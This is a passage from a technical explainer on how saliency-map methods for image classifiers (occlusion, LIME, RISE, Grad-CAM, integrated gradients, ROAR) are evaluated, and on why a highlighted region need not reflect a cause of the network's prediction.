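The first term increases with each hidden cell, the second increases with abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and the third is the class score that remains. Hiding a cell reduces the total only if it lowers the class score by more than it raises the first two terms combined.

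Occlusion tests one region at a time, LIME and RISE average over many combinations of regions, and a learned mask shows one combination that an optimiser found.

### A real intervention with an arbitrary fill

Hiding a region of an image measures the effect of a large change to the input, while an input gradient predicts the effect of a tiny one. If covering a dog's face lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.9 to 0.2, that drop is a causal effect of the pixel values on the network's output, regardless of how the output varies between the original and covered images. The measurement does not explain why those pixels are associated with the label in the training data.

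The size of the effect depends on the fill. Take a classifier with the logit $2a + b$, and a picture in which pixel $a$ has brightness 0.5 and pixel $b$ has 0.9. Replacing a pixel with the fill value lowers the logit by its weight times the difference in brightness:

| Fill | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −1.0 | −0.1 |

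The result depends on the colour of the covering square, even when the network and the picture stay the same. With a black square, $a$ ranks first. With a mid-grey square, $a$ has no effect, because that pixel is already mid-grey. With a white square, both pixels count as evidence against the class.

### When either of two features is enough

The size of the patch matters because features can stand in for each other. Consider

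$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

with both inputs at 1 and a fill of 0. Hiding either input leaves the output at 1, and hiding both removes it entirely. A network that recognises a zebra from its head or its flank would behave like this.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one patch over both | 1 (shared) | 1 (shared) |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | ½ | ½ |
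| LIME, weight halved for each hidden input | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| RISE | 1 | 1 |
| Learned mask, charge below ½ per input | hidden | hidden |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value starts with both inputs hidden and averages each input's effect over the two orders in which they can be restored. In either order, the first input restored raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets one half. Hiding the inputs one after the other in a single fixed order instead gives all the credit to the input hidden second, because the output stays at 1 until both are hidden.

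RISE gives each input a score of 1 because the output is 1 whenever the mask keeps that input. But a third input with no effect on the output would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. A high RISE score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores elsewhere in the image.

Occlusion's scores added up to twice the output for the minimum function in the first section. Here they add up to zero, so a reader of the map would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither feature. Occlusion correctly shows that removing one feature alone would not change the output, and the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide the credit between the two. Readers make mistakes when they treat the effect of removing a feature as its share of the credit, or the reverse.

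### Networks that respond to the fill

A person can ignore a grey square on a photograph, but a CNN's filters slide over the square as they do over the rest of the image and respond to its edges and corners as they would to any others. Jain and colleagues call the resulting error missingness bias.

One study compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers process the tokens as a set of any size, so the researchers could hide a patch by deleting its token without replacing it. For the ResNet-50, they had to black out the patch.

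When patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, the ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were hidden. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

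Changing the fill to the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel didn't reduce the bias much. Blurring did reduce it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the subject of a completely blurred photograph, so blurring also hides less. Very large patches reduced the bias somewhat. The transformer was also somewhat less biased than the ResNet-50 when it was given black patches instead of having tokens deleted, so the architecture accounts for part of the difference.

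The bias affects maps because an occlusion score adds the effect of losing the region to the effect of gaining a square. Suppose losing a dog's ear lowers the logit by 0.5 and losing a patch of white wall doesn't change it. Gaining a grey square lowers the logit by 0.8 on the wall, where the square stands out sharply, but by only 0.1 on the greyish ear. The wall then scores 0.8 and the ear scores 0.6.

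Jain and colleagues looked for such distortions in LIME. They made maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the patches agreed barely more than random rankings would. They then blacked out the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. The ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own LIME maps, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of the transformer, or chance. Learned masks did no better. The transformer's predictions clearly changed most often when the patches were chosen using its own maps.

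This result doesn't prove that the ResNet-50's maps were worthless, because the test also blacks out patches and may be unable to detect a good map. When the researchers retrained the ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its own LIME maps did better in the comparison. However, retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a network already in use. All the networks were trained with only simple augmentations, random crops and mirror images. Networks whose training already includes covered images may be less affected.

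Another remedy takes less computation and leaves the network unchanged. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear correction of the logits is enough to reduce the bias, and so calls the bias "superficial". If so, the network's last features may keep much of the information about the visible part of the image, and the fill may mainly skew how those features are converted into class scores. The method needs access to the logits, and the paper acknowledges that other classes of models may need more than a linear correction.

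### Masks that work like adversarial inputs

Another weakness of learned masks is that the optimiser can use any change that lowers the class score, and the smallest such change may have nothing to do with hiding an object. Adversarial perturbations work in the same way, combining many tiny changes that are harmless alone but all push the output in one direction.

A linear classifier shows the scale of the problem. Let an image have 224 × 224 pixels, each contributing +0.01 or −0.01 to the logit at random. A mask with one weight per pixel can darken only the positive half, by 5%. Nobody would notice, but the logit falls by

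$$25{,}088 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 12.5$$

With a 14 × 14 grid, each weight controls 256 pixels, whose contributions mostly cancel. Darkening the cells with positive totals by 5% lowers the logit by only about 0.6, which is a good reason to use a coarse grid. The penalty on abrupt changes and the added noise also discourage fine patterns. All three measures limit the exploit but don't rule it out. A mask that lowers the class score shows that such a change exists, but the reader still has to judge whether it amounts to removing something from the picture.

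### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers also score saliency maps by hiding parts of the image. The deletion and insertion scores, introduced with RISE, average the class probability as pixels disappear or reappear in the order the map ranks them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) gives the usual interpretation, that a steep fall in probability during deletion means the top-ranked pixels matter to the model's prediction. In the standard version, deletion replaces pixels with black, and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

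The two scores reward different things. Add an irrelevant third input to the maximum function and average the outputs after each of the three steps:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | ⅔ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | ⅔ | 0, 1, 1 | ⅔ |

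A ranking needs both redundant inputs at the top to get the best deletion score, but only one of them to get the best insertion score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the two scores add up to 1 when the fill is the same. This is true for their formula, which removes pixels from the bottom of the ranking, but not for the usual deletion from the top, as the first row shows.

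Deletion and insertion scores can also disagree on real maps. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a finer grid of patches improved one method's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion favours maps that mark a region sharply, while insertion favours spread-out ones, which would help explain why RISE scores so well on insertion.

The fill matters as much here as it does for the maps. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and fills that included noise, flat colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the fill. On MNIST digits, *Explaining by Removing* found that the test favoured explanations that removed features the same way it did, whether by filling with zeros or by another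 method. Shapley values scored best in both cases, probably because the curves, like Shapley values, test subsets of every size.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined how far such measures agree. They used one CNN trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input came first with the dataset's average colour as the fill, but SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, came first with random colours. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels first, so that a good map should cause little damage, the order of the methods reversed and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector ranks areas of uniform colour lowest, and painting over those with a flat colour removes little information.

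The ranking of saliency methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and 0 when the rankings are random. Values under 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48.

A correlation in Tomsett and colleagues' results suggests a reason. For SHAP maps, the damage from removing the top pixels and the damage from removing the bottom pixels had a correlation of 0.77 across images. If these scores measured map quality well, the two would not rise together, because with a better map, removing the top pixels does more damage and removing the bottom pixels does less. Much of an image's score probably reflects how easily the network's output for that image changes. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested a single model, so other networks may give more consistent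 results.

Average drop is the confidence the network loses when the photograph is multiplied by the map. A map at full strength everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports one comparison in which Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, against 66.42% for Grad-CAM.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments that existing evaluations contain implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. They also found that the maps provide too little information about the network's accuracy, the relationship between classes, and changes to the image. Deletion and insertion curves make at least two assumptions: that whatever fills the hidden pixels is neutral, and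 that one ranking of the pixels can be right no matter how many are removed or inserted.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the fill neutral by training the network on images that contain it. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should destroy the information the classifier needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better map.

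An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. After retraining on such images, the same architecture reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the model, not because information was lost.

Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad importance ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

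They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, with five training runs per condition. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of the datasets. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so each pair of columns compares accuracy on the lowest-ranked pixels with accuracy on the highest-ranked ones.

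| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% left | Birdsnap, bottom 10% left | Food 101, top 10% left | Food 101, bottom 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.81 | 44.33 | 69.08 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 | 77.31 | 75.69 |
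| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |

With all pixels present, accuracy was 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food 101. Judged by the accuracy left after removing pixels, the basic methods did worse than both random rankings and the edge detector, which uses no network. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did even worse. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and the similar VarGrad did far better than random.

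ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose that two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first feature at the top and the second at the bottom. After the first is removed, the new network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundancy. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network, and they test several amounts of removal to catch redundant features. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is hard to interpret. The retraining test by Shah and colleagues has the same limit.

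### What the retraining test rewards

Ranking pixels by signed score may partly explain the poor results in the table. It puts pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom, and these often lie on the object, as the top pixels do. For integrated gradients, the bottom 10% of pixels predicted the label almost as well as the top 10%, and both did far better than a random 10%.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues mainly criticised ROAR for leaving negatively scored features in the image, since these can still help a new network recognise the object. A feature can count against one class because it supports a similar one. Softmax makes this common, because a feature that raises the correct class's logit by 1 and most other logits by 2 lowers the correct class's probability and gets a negative score. In one of their tests with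 integrated gradients, ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores brought accuracy 6% below that after random removal. Hooker and colleagues had also found that squaring the scores made the basic methods perform slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the network's last layer, so that the layers being examined don't change. On a ResNet-50, they measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the important pixels and removing them. It was 2.84 for the input gradient, 9.58 for SmoothGrad and 21.50 for integrated gradients. They treat the strong result for integrated gradients, which its theory predicts, as evidence in favour of the test. That argument is partly circular, since the test is supposed to check the theory. The test also fills in removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, and *Explaining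 by Removing* found that this kind of match favours a method.

The sign doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects, whereas other methods remove scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether this shape alone is an advantage. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from CUB-200's bird photographs, and retrained:

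| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Hiding a solid rectangle of pixels can make the rectangle look like an excellent explanation, even though neither it nor a scattered pattern of pixels contains any information about the network. The network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid hole removes those neighbours too.

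Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. On ROAD, a revised version of the test, blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and the other filter in 76. The results were inconclusive only for Grad-CAM.

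SmoothGrad-Squared needs a comparison with random blobs as well as random pixels. Its 12.40% on Birdsnap is far below the 38.12% for random pixels, but part of that gap could come from the shape of what it removes. Keeping pixels instead of removing them probably reverses the bias, because a scattered tenth of a photograph gives a better impression of the whole than one solid piece does.

### Maps built to score well

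*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) searches for new Grad-CAM-type formulas that do well on measures based on hiding parts of an image, and presents this as a way to eliminate human bias. The formulas still inherit any bias in the measures.

Other methods search each image directly. A greedy search divides the image into regions and adds them one at a time, always choosing the region that raises the class score most. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 runs of the network. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that the greedy order can miss the best small set. Suppose region A alone gives a score of 0.6, and B or C alone gives 0.1. A with either of the others gives 0.7, while B and C together give 1. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives the best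 set at both sizes. Their method, TRACE, draws random sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. It can return the best set it finds without ranking the regions, or use that set as the start of a ranking.

Møller and colleagues train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce the map in one pass. During training, the program picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels that Ra-NEM ranks highest and adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the predicted class. Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the four, but scored 0.139 lower than RISE on VGG-16.

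A high score of this kind proves that the ranking controls the output on partly filled images. That may be all someone needs to find a small patch that is enough to produce the label. But it doesn't prove that the network uses the same pixels in the same way when the photograph is whole. Optimising for the score favours rankings that exploit the network's response to the fill, and the score doesn't distinguish them from rankings that identify the pixels the network uses in the whole photograph.

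Other tests support Ra-NEM, but less strongly than they appear to. Ra-NEM changed a ResNet-50's prediction by replacing only 16.8% of an image with zeros, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but black patches easily change that network's predictions anyway. Ra-NEM also passed a weight-randomisation test, but it takes the classifier's hidden responses as input. Randomising the classifier's weights scrambles that input, so the map would change even if the original had been a poor explanation.

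Møller and colleagues also varied the fill, here for ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN:

| Fill | RISE | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zero | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

The order stays the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE is about a third as large with blur as with zeros. Noise, zeros and blur are also the three fills used in Ra-NEM's training, so a fill not used in training would be a harder test.

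## Why a highlighted region need not be a cause of the prediction

A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a patch of lung, with the label "pneumonia" beside it, may draw two causal conclusions. The first is that the network's output would have been different if that patch had looked different. The second is that the patch's appearance has something to do with pneumonia in the patient. Either can be true without the other, because a network can depend on part of an image that has no connection with the disease and can ignore a part that shows the disease plainly.

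A region can also be associated with the label without causing it. Grass, for example, is associated with cows in photographs but does not cause them to be there. Most of the evidence on this point concerns only association. A reader who takes highlighted tissue as a sign of disease must assume at least that the two are associated.

### A network with no connection to the bottom of the image

Nobody knows in advance which regions an ordinary network's output depends on, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which they did know. They removed the final max-pooling step from VGG-16, so that the last convolutional layer passes 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells to the first fully connected layer. They set every weight from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept it there throughout training, so only the top five rows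 can affect the output.

A cell in the last layer responds to a much larger area than the 16 × 16 pixels beneath it, so the top five rows of cells still cover most of the photograph. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no route to the output, so painting over them cannot change any prediction. The classifier was otherwise realistic. Its top guess was right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. The drop was probably this small because the objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be centred.

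The test images had the same kind of animal on both sides of the cut. Each image in the STACK-MIX dataset joins the upper 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another with the same label. For STACK-GEN, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so that one animal lay mostly in the disconnected strip. Each dataset has one image for each of 100 animal classes.

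They measured the misplaced heat as

$$\frac{\lVert \text{scores in the bottom 54 rows}\rVert}{\lVert \text{all scores}\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The correct value is 0. A map with the same score everywhere would get $\sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$, which makes a useful yardstick. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100. The figures for Opti-CAM come from a later short version of the paper by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

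| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map, for comparison | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Squaring Grad-CAM's ratio of 22.7% gives the share of its squared scores that were in the wrong place, about 5%. The ratio itself is not the percentage of heat in the wrong place. It also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX. Still, seven of the eight methods put heat on an animal that could not have influenced the prediction, and Eigen-CAM, which uses no class score, did no better than a uniform map.

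The test images make the error more likely, because filters that respond to the animal above the cut also respond to the matching animal below it. A strip of plain lawn there would probably attract less heat. However, the measure is lenient, because it counts only heat in the last 54 pixel rows as an error, while the disconnected cells cover the bottom 144 rows of the enlarged map.

### How Grad-CAM loses position

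Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the gradient averaged over all the map's cells, so the weight doesn't show which cells the gradient came from. The method then applies that weight wherever the filter responds, regardless of the gradient there.

If a classifier has one feature map with two cells, and the logit is twice the response in the top cell, then the bottom cell has no effect on the logit.

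| | Top cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient of the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient × response | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| HiResCAM: the cell's own gradient × response | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 5 = 0 |

Grad-CAM scores the useless cell highest because the filter responds most strongly there. Draelos and Carin noticed the same fault and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by the gradient in its own cell, so a cell with zero gradient always scores zero.

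Averaging the gradients can also hide a real effect. If the logit is twice the top cell's response minus twice the bottom cell's, the gradients are 2 and −2, which average to zero. Grad-CAM then leaves both cells blank, although the output depends on both.

Measuring a feature map's effect by experiment instead of by gradients doesn't solve this problem if the whole map still gets a single weight. Ablation-CAM switches off an entire feature map and records how far the output falls, which measures the map's total effect across all positions. It then applies that weight everywhere the map is active, including places that contributed nothing to the output.

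How much Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients matters depends on the layers that follow. ResNets average each of their last feature maps and pass the averages to one linear layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients at that layer changes nothing, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as HiResCAM. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers have separate weights for every position, so gradients differ from cell to cell even without masking. Ordinary VGG networks therefore have the same mismatch as the masked network, but to a lesser degree.

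Enlarging the map can also misplace the highlight. Software draws the top five rows of cells over the top 80 rows of pixels, but in the masked network those cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170. The evidence behind a bright block can therefore lie up to 90 pixels below it. HiResCAM has the same problem because it also produces one score per cell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a smaller network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

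$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the image patch that the cell responds to. The bound is positive for any patch that is not completely black. It does not depend on the patch's position, so two equally bright patches have the same bound even if one is above the cut and the other below it.

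A positive expected score is a weaker result than it may seem, because Grad-CAM's final ReLU rules out negative scores. With random weights, the total before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given cell is not highlighted in about half of these networks. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, so the trained VGG-16 is better evidence that the problem persists after training.

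Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, at least by their own assessment. Its maps depend on the learned weights, but they can still highlight a region that the model does not use for its prediction.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Grad-CAM's loss of position is simple to fix, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to any method with two particular properties, whatever its formula.

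Completeness, described earlier for integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image. Some methods replace the baseline's output with the average output over many baseline images. Linearity here means that inputs that do not interact get the scores they would get on their own. When the network is a sum, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of input $j$ must depend only on $f_j$. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

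The theorems concern whether the output rises or falls, and whether it changes at all, when one input moves a limited distance from its present value. Someone who asks whether a classifier is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray wants to know whether the output changes at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a medical test. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none. Both are worst cases over all networks in the class. For any rule that looks only at the scores of a complete and linear method,

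$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss detects half of real effects and raises a false alarm half the time when there is no effect. A rule with a worst-case detection rate of 90% must have a worst-case false alarm rate of at least 90%.

One pixel is enough to show why. Let its brightness be 0.5 and the baseline 0, and ask about brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are five possible networks, each a continuous function made of straight pieces:

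| Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Output at baseline | Complete attribution | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rises from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| falls from 1 to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| stays at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rises from −1 to 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 10 |

If a region has an attribution of 0, changing it slightly may have no effect on the network's output, or may make the output rise or fall steeply. With an attribution of 1, the output may stay the same or rise. This is possible because completeness only requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline. The output can vary in any way near the image and still reach the required value at the baseline.

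The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution, a function can have that behaviour and also include a straight piece outside the neighbourhood whose slope produces that attribution. Linearity allows this to be done one pixel at a time, because the pixels' functions add up. ReLU networks can represent such functions. Two networks can therefore differ in the respect that the user asks about and still receive identical scores.

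The input gradient gives the correct answer in all five rows. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can reach a sensitivity and specificity of 1. The gradient did worse on the saturated function in the first section, where it was zero and integrated gradients correctly gave the whole effect of moving from the baseline. The two methods measure different effects, and a complete score is misleading when read as the effect of a small change.

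These are worst cases, so attributions might be more reliable for a trained network. There is also an average-case calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for baselines that meet a mild condition, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the functions.

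They then trained ten CNNs on each of three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test images per dataset, they sampled ten pixels, raised and lowered each one's value by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the direction and size of the change about as well as random guessing. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, but often did much better on tabular data such as credit records. Results were similar when the 10% limit was changed to anything from 1% to 50%.

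The gradient's failure fits the earlier evidence that slopes in image networks may hold over too small a range to matter. The theorem does not explain this failure, because it does not apply to the gradient. The experiment tested single pixels, but people usually judge whole regions of a heatmap, so it does not show how well a region's total score would do.

### Asking the network directly

Running the network on altered inputs avoids the problem. Suppose the output can change no faster than the pixel does, and the question is whether it moves by 0.01 anywhere as the pixel's brightness rises by up to 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, because it cannot get there any faster. A brightness picked at random from the range lands on that stretch with a probability of at least 0.2. Eleven random tries miss it with a probability of at most

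$$0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$$

so they detect the effect at least 91% of the time, and they never raise a false alarm if the output is constant.

The number of model runs needed to test how pixels affect the output grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in the output when ten pixels change by 5% takes about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Testing the effect of painting over a particular watermark takes only one extra run, although the result depends on the fill.

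The theorems leave out a good deal:

- They do not apply to Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE or other methods that lack completeness or linearity. Those methods may be better or worse.
- They need a class of networks rich enough to contain the counterexamples. For a linear model, the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly.
- They allow any network in the class, including ones that training would never produce. The image experiments suggest that training does not rescue the methods, but only for three small datasets.
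- They concern a neighbourhood that excludes at least part of the baseline. With one input and a single baseline image, a complete score is exactly the effect of switching to the baseline. With several inputs even that can fail, as the minimum function in the first section shows, where integrated gradients gave zero to an input whose removal took the output to zero.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the features differently. The paper's worked cases are linear models and decision trees, not CNNs, but correlation between inputs also means that a highlighted region need not be related to the label.

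### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose now that a map is perfectly right about the network. The highlighted region may still have no association with the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example that goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. The label $s$ is 1 or −1, $n$ is noise unrelated to it, and the classifier receives

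$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best classifier is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ and is never wrong. Yet $x_2$ contains only noise, so guessing the label from $x_2$ alone would do no better than chance. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

In a photograph, $x_1$ could be the brightness of an object and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it. The lighting affects both, so a classifier that has to judge how dark the object really is can subtract the wall's brightness to correct for the lighting, although the wall has nothing to do with the class.

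The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a map of absolute gradients gives the two inputs equal brightness. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the scores below when the baseline is zero. The label is 1 in every row.

| Noise n | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
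| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The scores in the last row measure the classifier correctly, but they make the uninformative input look like the evidence for the label and the informative one like evidence against it.

The suppressor can even have the larger weight. Wilming and colleagues also work out a version in which both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

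$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative input. Discarding low scores therefore doesn't remove suppressors from a map.

Deletion tests don't expose features like $x_2$ either. Without $x_2$, the classifier outputs $s + n$ and starts making mistakes, so a deletion test counts $x_2$ as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such tests share the limitation of the maps they are meant to check.

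Whether $x_2$ affects the output depends on how it changes. Darkening the wall in an image editor changes $x_2$ alone and alters the output, while dimming the lamp in the room changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and leaves the output the same. The classifier has learned to cancel out the lighting by giving weight to a pixel that records it. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. They give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from other inputs, and it is impossible to tell which from the weight alone.

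### Whether a highlighted suppressor is an error

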